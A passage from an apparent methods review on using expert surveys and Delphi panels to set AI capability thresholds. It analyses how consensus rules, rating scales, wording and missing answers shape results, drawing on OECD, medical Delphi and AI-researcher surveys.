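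Giving a distribution takes more effort, and experts' ranges may be too narrow. A distribution also can't replace an agreement scale when the question is whether a developer should halt training, because there is no true figure for experts to be uncertain about. Experts can still give distributions for the facts their recommendation depends on.

### How computer scientists rated AI on tests for adults

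The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, ran into most of these problems when it asked computer scientists what AI could do. Its *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* describes how 11 of them judged in 2021 whether AI could answer 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions from the OECD's test for adults. They had to assume that a team could spend up to a year and $1 million adapting existing techniques.

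The experts rated each question on a five-step scale from 0% (a firm No) to 100% (a firm Yes), with 50% labelled "Maybe". The scale combined their judgement of AI with their confidence in that judgement. They could also answer "Don't know". Four specialists in mathematical reasoning later rated the numeracy questions as well.

The OECD left out the "Don't knows" and counted the other answers in three ways. The first count treated 75% and 100% as Yes and 0% and 25% as No, and ignored the Maybes. The second gave the less certain answers of 25% and 75% a smaller weight. The third used the same weights but counted each Maybe as half a Yes, because some experts seemed to use it for a hesitant Yes. The table, based on the OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, shows how many questions the experts agreed on.

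| Questions and majority required | Maybes ignored | Unsure answers weighted less, Maybes ignored | Unsure answers weighted less, Maybes as half a Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy (57), more than half | 54 | 53 | 54 |
| Literacy (57), two-thirds | 48 | 30 | 42 |
| Numeracy (56), more than half | 53 | 42 | 48 |
| Numeracy (56), two-thirds | 18 | 3 | 8 |

Under the two-thirds rule, the experts agreed on between 30 and 48 literacy questions, depending on how the same answers were counted. The estimate of what AI could do changed much less. By simple majority, AI could answer about 70% of the harder literacy questions under all three counts. The numeracy estimates were also broadly similar, except on the hardest questions, where AI's share fell from 40% to 25%, but this was only a change from two of five questions to one of four.

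Ignoring uncertain answers can leave very few people to settle a question. On ten of the literacy questions, at least four of the 11 experts answered Maybe or "Don't know", which left at most seven, so four were enough for a majority. To check whether such questions had distorted its results, the OECD removed every literacy question with three or more uncertain answers. AI's estimated performance stayed roughly the same, though it fell somewhat on the harder questions.

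The share of uncertain answers was also a poor measure of disagreement, because experts who disagree can each be confident in their view. Uncertain answers made up 20% of the answers on literacy but only 12% on numeracy, where the experts disagreed far more. Five of the 15 numeracy experts gave AI an average rating of 20% or less, and four gave it 80% or more.

The OECD called its method a modified Delphi. The experts received their own ratings alongside the group's averages, then met online for four hours, ten days after the survey. They focused on the questions they disagreed on most and could then change their answers, but none of the 11 did.

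The discussion showed that much of the experts' disagreement was about what the OECD had asked, rather than about AI. Some had judged whether engineers could build a system for each question, while others had imagined a single general system that could handle the whole test and similar tasks. For example, one question asked for a salesperson's travel expenses, based on a logbook of miles driven. The first group thought a system trained on similar tables could answer it. The second group accepted that this might be true, but doubted that one system could answer it and all the other questions.

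The OECD clarified the instructions before the four specialists gave their ratings, adding examples and asking them to describe one system for the whole test. Their ratings still ranged from very low to mostly positive, although in discussion they agreed that AI could not yet solve the numeracy test but soon would. Three of them counted the progress they expected during the year allowed for development, while the one with the lowest ratings considered only existing techniques.

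A survey on capability thresholds could easily have the same problem. Two experts may give opposite answers on whether a model can plan a laboratory procedure because only one of them allows for extra training and software tools. A "don't know" option would not reveal this, since both may be sure of their answers.

Baret, Révai and colleagues reviewed the OECD's series of expert studies. They report that experts often explained in the meetings how they would change their ratings, but never went back to the survey to change them. Later studies dropped the second questionnaire. The ratings never reached adequate agreement, but when the reviewers also considered the discussions, they found overall consensus in most cases.

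This is good evidence that discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but weaker evidence of consensus. The experts spoke in front of one another, so they were not anonymous, and nobody recorded each expert's final answer privately. A short second questionnaire on the disputed questions might have shown whether everyone shared the view that emerged in the meeting.

The OECD also changed how it reported uncertainty. In a study using science questions from PISA (the OECD's test for 15-year-olds), *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* counted "Maybe" answers, "Don't know" answers and confidence ratings between 40% and 60% as uncertain. This makes it easy to find questions that need another look, but it again combines experts who lack knowledge with experts who think the chances are about even.

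The OECD began to rely more on direct tests of AI because the expert ratings were costly to collect and agreed poorly. *Putting AI to the test* compares how the GPT models behind ChatGPT and 15-year-olds performed on PISA tasks. When many experts answer "don't know" to a question about what a model can do, testing the model may be more useful than running another survey round.

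## How consensus is defined and reported

Besides deciding how to count undecided experts, organisers have to choose a measure of agreement, a cut-off and a rating scale. In both Delphi studies and single-round surveys, the same answers can count as consensus under one combination of these choices but not under another.

### The same answers under different rules

Suppose 100 experts rate the statement "developers should halt training once a model can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure" on a five-point scale. Two strongly disagree (1), four disagree (2), 20 are neutral (3), 52 agree (4) and 22 strongly agree (5). The mean is 3.88 and the median is 4.

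| Rule for consensus | Result | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range of at most 1 | Quartiles at 3 and 4, a range of 1 | Yes |
| At least 70% agree or strongly agree | 74% | Yes |
| At least 75% agree or strongly agree | 74% | No |
| At least 90% within one point of the median, and more than 60% on it | 94% and 52% | No |

Organisers of a multi-round panel on AI have used the rule in the bottom row. One neutral expert would have to switch to "agree" for the statement to pass the 75% rule, and nine would have to switch for it to pass the rule in the bottom row.

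The percentage of experts who agree with a statement measures support for it, while the interquartile range measures only how spread out their answers are. If every expert chose the neutral answer, the interquartile range would be zero and the statement would count as having reached consensus. Readers therefore can't tell from a report of consensus under the interquartile range rule whether the experts endorsed the statement.

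Percentage agreement is by far the most common measure of consensus. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies published between January 2018 and April 2021. Of these, 81% used percentage agreement, 20% a measure of spread and 21% a mean or median, with some studies combining them. The percentage cut-offs ranged from 40% to 100%, with a median of 75%. The most common were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67) and 75% (49). The statement about halting training would have passed at the 70% cut-off and failed at the other two. In 12% of the studies, the reviewers could not work out how the percentage was calculated, for example which points on the scale counted as agreement.

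These figures probably make the field look better than it is, because the review covered only studies that defined consensus. Schifano and Niederberger had excluded 194 others because the papers did not make clear either that the study was a Delphi or how it determined consensus. Diamond and colleagues had published recommendations in 2014 on reporting these points.

The word "consensus" has no fixed meaning. Schifano and Niederberger mention one classification in which 70% agreement is "high" consensus, and another in which consensus requires at least 75% and anything from 50% to just below 75% is "majority agreement". The statement about halting training, with 74% agreement, has high consensus under the first classification but only majority agreement under the second.

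### What a mean hides

A second panel of 100 experts could have the same mean and the same percentage agreement as the first, yet be deeply divided.

| | Clustered panel | Split panel |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree (1) | 2 | 26 |
| Disagree (2) | 4 | 0 |
| Neutral (3) | 20 | 0 |
| Agree (4) | 52 | 8 |
| Strongly agree (5) | 22 | 66 |
| Mean | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Agree or strongly agree | 74% | 74% |
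| Median | 4 | 5 |
| Interquartile range | 1 | 4 |
| Pairs of experts who gave the same answer | 35% | 50% |

The 26 experts who don't support a halt are mostly neutral in the clustered panel but all strongly opposed in the split panel. A regulator would want to know this before adopting the threshold, since the opponents may have seen a serious flaw in it.

Some measures of agreement are even higher for the split panel. A larger share of pairs of panellists gave the same answer, because all 26 opponents chose one answer and 66 of the 74 supporters chose another. The most popular answer also had more support (66%, against 52% in the other panel).

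The interquartile range only just reveals the split. If two of the 26 opponents changed their answer to "strongly agree", the lower quartile would rise from 1 to 4 and the range would fall from 4 to 1. The panel would then pass the rule with 24 experts still strongly opposed, because the interquartile range leaves out the lowest quarter of the answers.

A limit on opposition is a better safeguard. The medical panels required that fewer than 15% of a group give a low rating, and the split panel would fail a similar rule. Publishing how many experts chose each answer would also reveal the split.

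### How the rating scale changes the result

In *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020) asked 87 patients to rate 19 possible goals of knee replacement on each of three scales. The patients were awaiting the operation at five German hospitals.

On the three-point scale, patients could rate each goal as a "main goal", a "secondary goal" or "no goal". The researchers treated "main goal" as equivalent to "very important", the top answer on the five-point scale, and to a score of 7 to 9 on the nine-point scale, where those three scores were labelled "important". They then counted how many of the 19 goals reached each cut-off.

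| Cut-off | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| 70% | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| 80% | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

At the common cut-off of 75%, the nine-point scale produced consensus on more than twice as many goals as the five-point scale. Greater strength, for example, was a main goal for 79% of the patients; 61% rated it "very important", and 93% gave it at least 7 on the nine-point scale.

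Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, say that fewer answer options make consensus more likely, other things being equal. This might suggest the opposite of the knee study's result, but that study changed more than the number of options. Its rule accepted three of the nine points on the longest scale but only one of five on the middle one, and "important" is easier to agree with than "very important". The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of the number of points, but it shows that a percentage means little unless readers know the scale and which answers counted towards consensus.

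The patients filled in the questionnaire again between two days and two weeks later, without seeing anyone else's answers. On the five-point scale, the number of goals that reached 75% rose from six to seven, with climbing stairs and overall health now reaching it and a long-lasting implant falling below it. The figure for climbing stairs rose from 74.7% to 77.0%, a net change of two patients. In a Delphi, organisers could easily have mistaken a change like this for the effect of feedback.

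### Nine measures in a simulated Delphi

In *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015) tested how study design and experts' willingness to conform affect measures of consensus. They simulated three-round Delphis on a ten-point scale. The first-round answers were random, so they reflected no knowledge or shared opinion. In each later round, the simulated experts moved towards the average of the nearest large cluster of answers. A conformity setting determined how far they moved, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way, after rounding).

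The standard panel had 20 experts, 12 questions and a conformity of 0.5. Birko and colleagues varied one of these at a time, ran each version 1,000 times and recorded the median of each measure. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest medians.

| Measure | What it captures | 6 to 40 questions | 6 to 50 experts | Conformity 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | Matching pairs, corrected for chance | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.504 |
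| Conger's kappa | The same, with a different correction | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.501 |
| Pairwise agreement | Pairs who gave the same answer | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.480 |
| Mode | Experts who chose the most popular answer | 0.004 | 0.116 | 0.429 |
| Clustered pairwise agreement | Pairs in the same cluster of answers | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.268 |
| De Moivre index | Questions with a unanimous answer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.250 |
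| Clustered mode | Experts in the most popular cluster | 0.008 | 0.130 | 0.200 |
| Extreme clustered agreement | Pairs who share the same end of the scale | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.087 |
| Interquartile range | Spread of the middle half | 0.000 | 0.396 | 0.083 |

The two kappas compare the observed share of matching pairs, P, with the share expected by chance, Pₑ, using the formula (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ). A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. All the answers began as random numbers, but changing how readily the experts conformed still changed both kappas by about 0.5, so the correction for chance does not remove agreement that comes from conformity.

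The interquartile range hardly changed with conformity, probably because the simulated experts moved to the nearest cluster and could end up in tight clusters far apart, like the split panel above. Pairwise agreement rises as each cluster tightens, while the interquartile range still includes the gap between clusters. But the interquartile range was the measure most sensitive to panel size. Its value of 0.396 is a fraction of the scale's full length, or about 3.6 points, so the same cut-off may be much easier to meet with six experts than with 50, or the reverse.

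The simulation shows that a panel with no knowledge of the subject can still reach a high final score on most of these measures. Its results can't be used to estimate how much of the agreement in a real Delphi comes from conformity, because real experts don't start with random answers and can respond to reasons, which the simulation left out.

Panel size also affects single-round surveys, through chance. Suppose 70% of all the experts in a field support a threshold and organisers draw respondents at random. A survey of 20 would have about a 42% chance of finding at least 75% support, compared with about 16% for a survey of 100. Small panels are more likely to cross a cut-off by chance, and chance can also leave a panel below a cut-off that the whole field would meet.

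### Choosing the rule after seeing the answers

There are so many rules for defining consensus that organisers who choose one after seeing the answers can usually get the result they hoped for. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018) drew attention to this problem in Delphi studies in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*. According to a later account by two of them in the RAND manual, they compared five types of measure: a median alone, a mean alone, each of these combined with a measure of spread, and the percentage who agreed. Depending on the measure, the conclusion ranged from consensus on almost all the questions to consensus on none.

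Organisers can change the cut-off after seeing the results without meaning to mislead anyone. A team that set a 75% cut-off and found 74% agreement may remember that many published studies use 70%, and conclude that 75% was too strict. The team might never have reconsidered the cut-off if agreement had been 76%. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* summarises Grant and colleagues' argument that readers can't rule out such choices unless the researchers registered their plan in advance.

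In the review by Schifano and Niederberger, 36% of the papers reported that the researchers had defined consensus beforehand, 3% reported that they had done so afterwards, and 61% did not report the timing. Many of the researchers in that 61% may well have defined consensus beforehand, but readers can't check.

De Mauroy, Weiss and colleagues (2010) were unusually open about adjusting their standard for consensus. In *7th SOSORT consensus paper*, on treating excessive curvature of the upper back, they explained that they had divided consensus into grades "due to the low Consensus in general on this topic". Agreement above 90% was strong, 75% to 89% good and 51% to 74% weak. Eight respondents said that specialists usually prescribed daily exercises at home and three said they did not (73% agreement). The paper reports this as "a consensus for home exercises" without adding that it was a weak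 one.

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, criticise studies that use arbitrary percentage cut-offs and pay little attention to the reasons behind the ratings. Their framework still uses cut-offs, such as at least 75% agreement for "strong consensus", but also considers the experts' reasons. If experts give different ratings but their explanations show that they would agree under certain conditions, the item counts as "conditional consensus". This could help with AI thresholds, where one expert may oppose a halt only because competitors would continue, and another may support it only if competitors stop too. But the facilitator decides whether the explanations are compatible, and so has more discretion than with a fixed percentage. A second person could classify the explanations independently to show how much the result depends on the facilitator.

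Registering a plan means depositing a dated copy in a public archive before collecting answers. A useful plan for either design specifies the exact statements and scale, which answers count as agreement, which respondents are included in each percentage, and the cut-off. A plan for a Delphi should also specify the number of rounds or the stopping rule, and what will happen to items that pass or fail in each round. *Prioritising measures and interventions to strengthen research reproducibility* describes a Delphi whose organisers registered their protocol on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, before collecting data.

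Registering a consensus rule doesn't make it sensible, since a team could register a 51% cut-off and follow it faithfully. Researchers should still be free to try other measures, as long as they report which one they had planned to use. If a capability threshold reaches consensus under the registered rule and every reasonable alternative, readers can be more confident that the agreement doesn't depend on the choice of rule.

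### What readers need from each design

A percentage and the word "consensus" are not enough to evaluate either kind of study. Readers need the following information.

| Information | Single-round survey | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | Number of experts who chose each answer | The same for every round |
| Base for each percentage | Number included, and how many were left out as undecided or missing | The same for every round |
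| Participation | Numbers invited, started and finished | The same, plus losses after each round |
| Change over time | Not applicable | First-round and final results, including first-round results for those who stayed |
| Changes to items | Exact wording, and any items left out of the results | The same, plus every item reworded, added or dropped between rounds |
| Subgroups | Size and answers of each group | The same, including how many of each group remained at the end |

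A panel's mix of subgroups can determine whether a statement reaches consensus. Suppose the 100 experts in the clustered panel include 60 safety researchers, of whom 51 (85%) support a halt, and 40 engineers, of whom 23 (57.5%) do. Overall agreement is 74%. If the panel instead had 80 safety researchers and 20 engineers, with the same rate of support within each group, agreement would be about 80% and the statement would pass the 75% rule. Schifano and Niederberger cite advice to analyse groups separately once each has 15 to 20 members.

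In small panels, head counts are clearer than percentages because different percentage cut-offs can require the same number of votes. For *Prevention Strategies for All Hospital-Onset Urinary Tract Infections*, Septimus, Arya and colleagues (2026) asked 17 experts to vote on recommendations, and required 15 votes for strong consensus and 13 for moderate consensus. With 17 people, any cut-off from 71% to 76% requires the same 13 votes.

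Their report sets "no consensus" at fewer than 12 votes, which leaves a result of exactly 12 without a category, and in one place it misstates the size of the panel as 18. The panel answered a survey, met to discuss and revise the statements, and then answered a final survey. The main table gives only the final percentages, so readers can't tell from it whether the meeting changed the experts' minds or the new wording made the statements easier to accept.

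### What the reporting guidelines require

Researchers have written several checklists to improve this kind of reporting. One of them, CREDES, was published in 2017 and developed for palliative care. *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics* reproduces part of it. Under CREDES, organisers should justify using Delphi and any changes they make to the method. They should define consensus in advance unless the study is exploratory. They should also state what will happen to items in the next round, what will end the process, and what they will do if the panel fails to agree. Finally, they should test the material they give panellists, in case it biases the answers.

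ACCORD (2024) covers consensus methods in health research, including Delphi, meetings and other formats. *Publisher preferences for a journal transparency tool* followed it, registered a protocol, and published the anonymised votes from the first two rounds, so others can recalculate the results under a different consensus rule.

DELPHISTAR (2024) is a reporting guideline for Delphi studies in the health and social sciences. Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues developed it using a Delphi, described in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (2024), in which Delphi researchers rated 65 possible requirements on a seven-point scale. They kept an item if at least 75% of the answers were 6 or 7, which left 38. These include the definition of consensus, the study protocol, the stopping rule, the numbers invited and taking part in each round, the results of every round, any departures from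 the plan, and how the organisers handled disagreement.

Several useful requirements missed the cut-off. 73% of the panel wanted organisers to report how they dealt with refusals and dropouts, and the same share wanted information on experts' competence, including conflicts of interest. Only 63% wanted the type of scale reported, even though the knee study had shown how much it can matter, and 61% wanted the data made available. A 70% cut-off would have included at least four more items, among them those on dropouts and competence.

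The base used for the percentages also affected which items made the list. In the first round, 66 of the 91 experts, or 72.5%, wanted organisers to explain how they dealt with missing expertise. The published figure is 75%, which implies a base of 88, presumably because three experts chose "cannot evaluate this item" or gave no answer. The items on the study protocol and on feedback to separate groups also passed in their rounds only because the base was smaller than the panel. Readers can see this because Niederberger and colleagues published the counts alongside the percentages.

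The study also reported participation in full. It invited 934 experts, of whom 91 completed the first round and 56 completed the third. The final round therefore represents 6% of those invited, which matters more to readers than the 81% who continued from the second round to the third.

Most of these requirements also apply to a single-round survey. Its organisers can define consensus in advance, register a plan, explain how they chose the experts, and report the wording, participation, bases and subgroups. Only the items on feedback, stopping and changes between rounds are specific to Delphi. A survey can also have a predefined cut-off, although *Expert Consensus Develops Multidisciplinary Pathway for Cancer Pain Management in Italy* distinguishes its Delphi from a survey partly by this feature.

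Surveys have their own checklist, CROSS, but *Curriculum and assessment tool for less invasive surfactant administration* used it for a Delphi. Conversely, Speed and Metwally call two of their studies "single-round Delphi", so readers can't assume from the name "Delphi" that experts saw any feedback or had a chance to revise their answers.

*Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, a review of 86 studies on ear, nose and throat medicine, rated three (3.5%) as good on DELPHISTAR's measure of completeness. Many of the studies probably appeared before DELPHISTAR, but the missing details included basic ones such as how organisers chose the panel and when they decided to stop. Niederberger and colleagues expect the effect of their guideline to depend partly on whether journals require it and check that authors follow it.

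## Single-round surveys on AI thresholds

Before studying thresholds, Schuett worked on a smaller survey about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), the researchers invited 92 experts from these companies, academia and civil society to rate 50 statements about what the companies should do. They received 51 responses (55%). With so few respondents, each expert accounts for about two percentage points, and a statement needs 39 supporters to reach 75% agreement.

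In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues ran a larger survey, this time about thresholds. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI policy experts and 111 AI researchers outside it. Of these 379 experts, 166 (44%) took part. They rated their agreement with 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2), or chose "I don't know". They could skip any statement and add comments. The OECD also held a public consultation with six open questions, which drew 45 participants.

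### What the experts wanted from capability thresholds

Schuett and colleagues collected evidence about what thresholds are for and who should set them, but did not ask where any particular threshold should be. Their results therefore leave open, for example, how much uplift to a novice is too much. The table gives the mean scores for the main statements about capability thresholds.

| Statement | Mean |
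|---|---|
| **Capability thresholds should help determine whether to** | |
| add mitigations (safeguards) | 1.21 |
| deploy a system | 0.79 |
| withdraw or shut down a deployed system | 0.71 |
| pause development | 0.50 |
| **A company whose system exceeds one should** | |
| add mitigations | 1.23 |
| tell its board of directors | 1.20 |
| tell an independent public body | 1.16 |
| tell the government | 1.04 |
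| prepare a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) | 0.97 |
| pause if it cannot put adequate mitigations in place | 0.83 |

Support was strongest for adding safeguards and weaker for steps that would burden a developer more. The agreement on safeguards is less useful than its score suggests, because the experts also agreed that nobody yet knows which mitigations would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13). They also agreed that the limits of current model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21). A developer and a regulator could therefore both accept the principle of adding safeguards and still disagree about how to apply it to any given model.

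The experts wanted panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people to set the thresholds (1.08). They opposed leaving the job to companies alone (−1.43) or governments alone (−0.42). They gave only moderate support to basing risk thresholds on surveys of expert opinion (0.63), about the same as for borrowing thresholds from other industries (0.61) or using cost-benefit analysis (0.59).

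Pausing development was one of the most contested uses of a capability threshold. The mean answer was 0.50, halfway between neutral and "somewhat agree", with a standard deviation of 0.958, and 21.7% of the experts were neutral. These figures are enough to estimate how many experts agreed. The average of the squared answers equals the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the mean, or 1.17. When squared, a "somewhat" answer counts as 1 and a "strongly" answer as 4, so about 13% of the answers must have been strong and 65% mild. To produce a mean of 0.50, between 58% and 68% of the experts must have agreed. The lower figure drops by a few points if the neutral share is a percentage of everyone, including those who answered "don't know". Either way, the statement would have missed the common 75% cut-off for consensus.

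Support for a pause rose from 0.50 to 0.83 in a later statement that applied only to companies that could not put adequate mitigations in place. Some experts may have opposed a pause because they expected safeguards to be enough. However, support for pausing at red lines rose about as much, from 0.93 to 1.27, although the later statement added no such condition. Either of two other differences could explain the rise. The later statements were about what companies should do, while the earlier ones were about what thresholds should be used for, and about 20 fewer people answered the later ones.

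### Where private-sector experts differed

Schuett and colleagues compared experts from the private sector with everyone else. These are the five differences they report.

| Statement | Private sector | Others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use training compute thresholds to pick out systems for further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 | −0.96 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models, whose weights are broadly available | −0.42 | 0.52 | −0.93 |
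| Tell an independent public body when a system exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 | −0.83 |
| Limited evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set | 0.67 | 1.45 | −0.79 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 | −0.78 |

With 98 statements to compare, a few differences would look significant by chance. These five are probably not all flukes, because each confidence interval ends at least 0.29 points short of zero. One interval is misprinted as −0.148 to −0.43, which does not include the difference of −0.955. If the first limit should be −1.48, the difference falls exactly in the middle.

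The paper doesn't give the size of each group. All ten means are consistent with groups of 12 and 33 people, or of 24 and 66. The published share of private-sector respondents, 21.6%, is 25 of the 116 people who completed the survey. The comparison left out one of those 25 if it used 24, or about half of them if it used 12. In a group of 12, one expert switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would raise the mean by a third of a point.

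Commercial interest could explain why private-sector experts were less supportive of outside scrutiny, and the survey's second most popular statement was that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). But people who train models may also know more about how easily a developer can stay under a compute limit. The scores cannot separate the two explanations. A Delphi study that shared each side's reasons would at least let the other experts judge them.

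### Missing answers and mismatched totals

Long surveys lose respondents, as Delphi studies do. Each statement under the first question received 158 to 161 answers, but each one under the last received 112 to 114, about 30% fewer. If people who doubted the value of thresholds dropped out sooner, the later scores would be too favourable. Schuett and colleagues could test this by comparing the early answers of people who finished with those of people who dropped out, but they do not report such a comparison.

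The survey's flow chart shows 116 people who completed it and 55 who did not, a total of 171, which is five more than the 166 who took part. The percentages for gender and country fit a total of 116, so the 55 is more likely to be wrong.

A larger discrepancy affects the "don't know" answers. The five statements with the highest shares of these answers were all about how many thresholds there should be, and the paper's main chart lists between 114 and 120 answers to each statement under that question. Two of the published shares, 12.4% and 9.9%, don't correspond to a whole number of people for any total in that range. All five shares fit a total of 161, the largest number of answers that any statement received.

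| Statement | Published "don't know" share | People, if the total is 161 | Share of 114–120 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two tiers of training compute thresholds | 13.7% | 22 | 18–19% |
| A single training compute threshold | 12.4% | 20 | 17–18% |
| A single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | 9.9% | 16 | 13–14% |
| Two tiers of risk thresholds | 9.3% | 15 | about 13% |
| More than two tiers of risk thresholds | 8.7% | 14 | about 12% |

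By this arithmetic, the percentages don't match the numbers of answers in the chart, but we can't tell from it which are wrong, or why. If someone divided the correct counts by 161, the true shares among people who answered these statements are more than a third higher than the published ones.

Three of the same statements also had some of the highest neutral shares: 25.4% for more than two tiers of risk thresholds, 24.2% for at least two tiers of compute thresholds and 23.6% for two tiers of risk thresholds. The highest was 32.2%, for whether thresholds should be numerical. It is harder to tell which total these percentages are based on. For example, the 21.7% who were neutral about pausing development could be 30 of the 138 people who answered that statement or 35 of 161.

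Even on the published figures, nearly 38% of the experts took no side on whether there should be at least two tiers of compute thresholds, which the mean of 0.24 does not show. Several participants commented that the best number of thresholds depends on the circumstances, so some of the neutral and "don't know" answers may have meant "it depends".

These discrepancies make it harder to judge how many experts had no view, which matters when deciding whether to ask a question again. They don't affect the mean scores, which are the survey's main results.

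### How divided the experts were

Schuett and colleagues describe the experts as divided over training compute thresholds. Responses to the statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.97, the largest in the survey.

On this scale, the standard deviation would be 2 if a panel split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", 1.41 if a fifth of the panel chose each of the five answers, and 1 if the panel split evenly between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree". The most contested statement in the survey had a standard deviation slightly below that of the last case.

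Many patterns of answers would produce these two figures. In one, 8 of 100 experts strongly agree, 38 agree, 31 are neutral, 20 disagree and 3 strongly disagree. In another, 64 agree and 36 disagree, which gives nearly the same standard deviation (0.96). In both cases the experts lack consensus but are not split into two strongly opposed camps. The paper's chart shows the real distribution as coloured bars without percentages.

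Other answers suggest that the experts disagreed less about compute than a mean of 0.28 implies, and much of the argument seems to be about how much weight to give it. They strongly agreed that nobody should rely on training compute alone to decide whether a system is unacceptably risky (1.20), and leaned towards using it to choose systems for closer examination (0.68). In the public consultation, 26 participants wanted compute thresholds used alongside other types, three thought compute was enough on its own, and four strongly opposed using it.

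The words Schuett and colleagues use for the scores also make some differences look larger than they are. They write that participants "somewhat agreed" about pausing development, with a mean of 0.50, but "neither agreed nor disagreed" about giving companies the main responsibility for mitigations, with a mean of 0.48. Two or three people moving one step along the scale could close that gap. The paper does not give a rule for when a mean counts as agreement.

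### Which disagreements a second round might remove

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their terms were unclear. "Future-proof" could mean that a threshold should survive technological change or that governments should update it often. They intended the second meaning and wrote in the statement that thresholds should be "updated periodically", but they think the term may still have confused people. "Enforceable" could describe a property of the threshold or the legal powers a government should create.

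Both statements were among the five most popular in the survey, with means of 1.47 and 1.46. An expert who wants a fixed limit that companies can plan around and one who wants a new limit every year could both support "future-proof" thresholds. If the organisers split that statement in two and asked again, agreement might fall because the clearer wording revealed a disagreement that the first round hid. That would count as a failure if a Delphi were judged only by how far its answers converge.

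Clearer wording might also reduce disagreement about auditors. The experts only weakly supported having "unaccredited or accredited third-party auditors" check whether systems exceed thresholds (0.46), and their answers varied more than on all but a few other statements, placing it among the five with the most spread. They clearly favoured accredited third parties (1.28). Some who insist on accreditation probably rejected the broader wording, so asking about unaccredited auditors separately in a second round could settle much of the disagreement.

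The dispute over separate thresholds for open models would be harder to settle. Part of it may be factual, such as how much harm becomes possible once anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards. Evidence and reasons could narrow that part. Experts may also disagree about how to weigh that harm against the benefits of open research, or about which companies should bear the cost of the rules. Those disagreements could remain even if the experts understood each other perfectly.

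Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable way to govern AI. This is the survey's largest gap, and repeating the questionnaire wouldn't fill it either. They acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are suitable, but some participants raised doubts anyway. A classical Delphi starts by asking the panel what the issues are, so it could have put those doubts to everyone in the next round.

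The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute later brought experts together at the AI Action Summit to discuss thresholds, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. However, only a new private vote by the same 166 people would show whether they had changed their answers.

### How wording changes forecasts

A single-round survey can measure the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to random groups. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The journal version appeared in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023.

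Survey respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half were given fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half were given fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability for each. The first group's forecasts implied a 50% chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

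The result also depended on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. The combined forecasts from both formats gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. The gap is surprising, because a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused it, but the two versions also differed in other ways. Respondents to the occupations version first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and only respondents to the tasks version were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

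A government that expected a dangerous capability in 17 years might prepare very differently from one that expected it in 34. A Delphi that used the same wording in every round would not reveal the effect of wording on forecasts, because panellists would see only one another's answers to that version. Organisers would have to give different wordings to random halves of the panel, as Grace and colleagues did. Schuett and colleagues gave everyone the same statements, so the effect of phrasing on their results is unknown.

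Wording matters less for some questions. Respondents also estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that three of the four versions of this question had a median of 5% and the other 10%. But the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%, so whether a majority held that view depended on the version.

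The surveys are also hard to compare over time. Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey put the 50% date for all tasks at 2060, 13 years later than the 2023 survey did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the shift to an earlier date may be a real response to progress or may continue an old habit of expecting AGI in 15 to 25 years. The 2022 survey had only 738 respondents, from two conferences, while the 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals. Researchers from the newly added venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample is unlikely to explain the whole change. Researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly to see who changed their mind and by how much.

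### An expert panel that answers in waves

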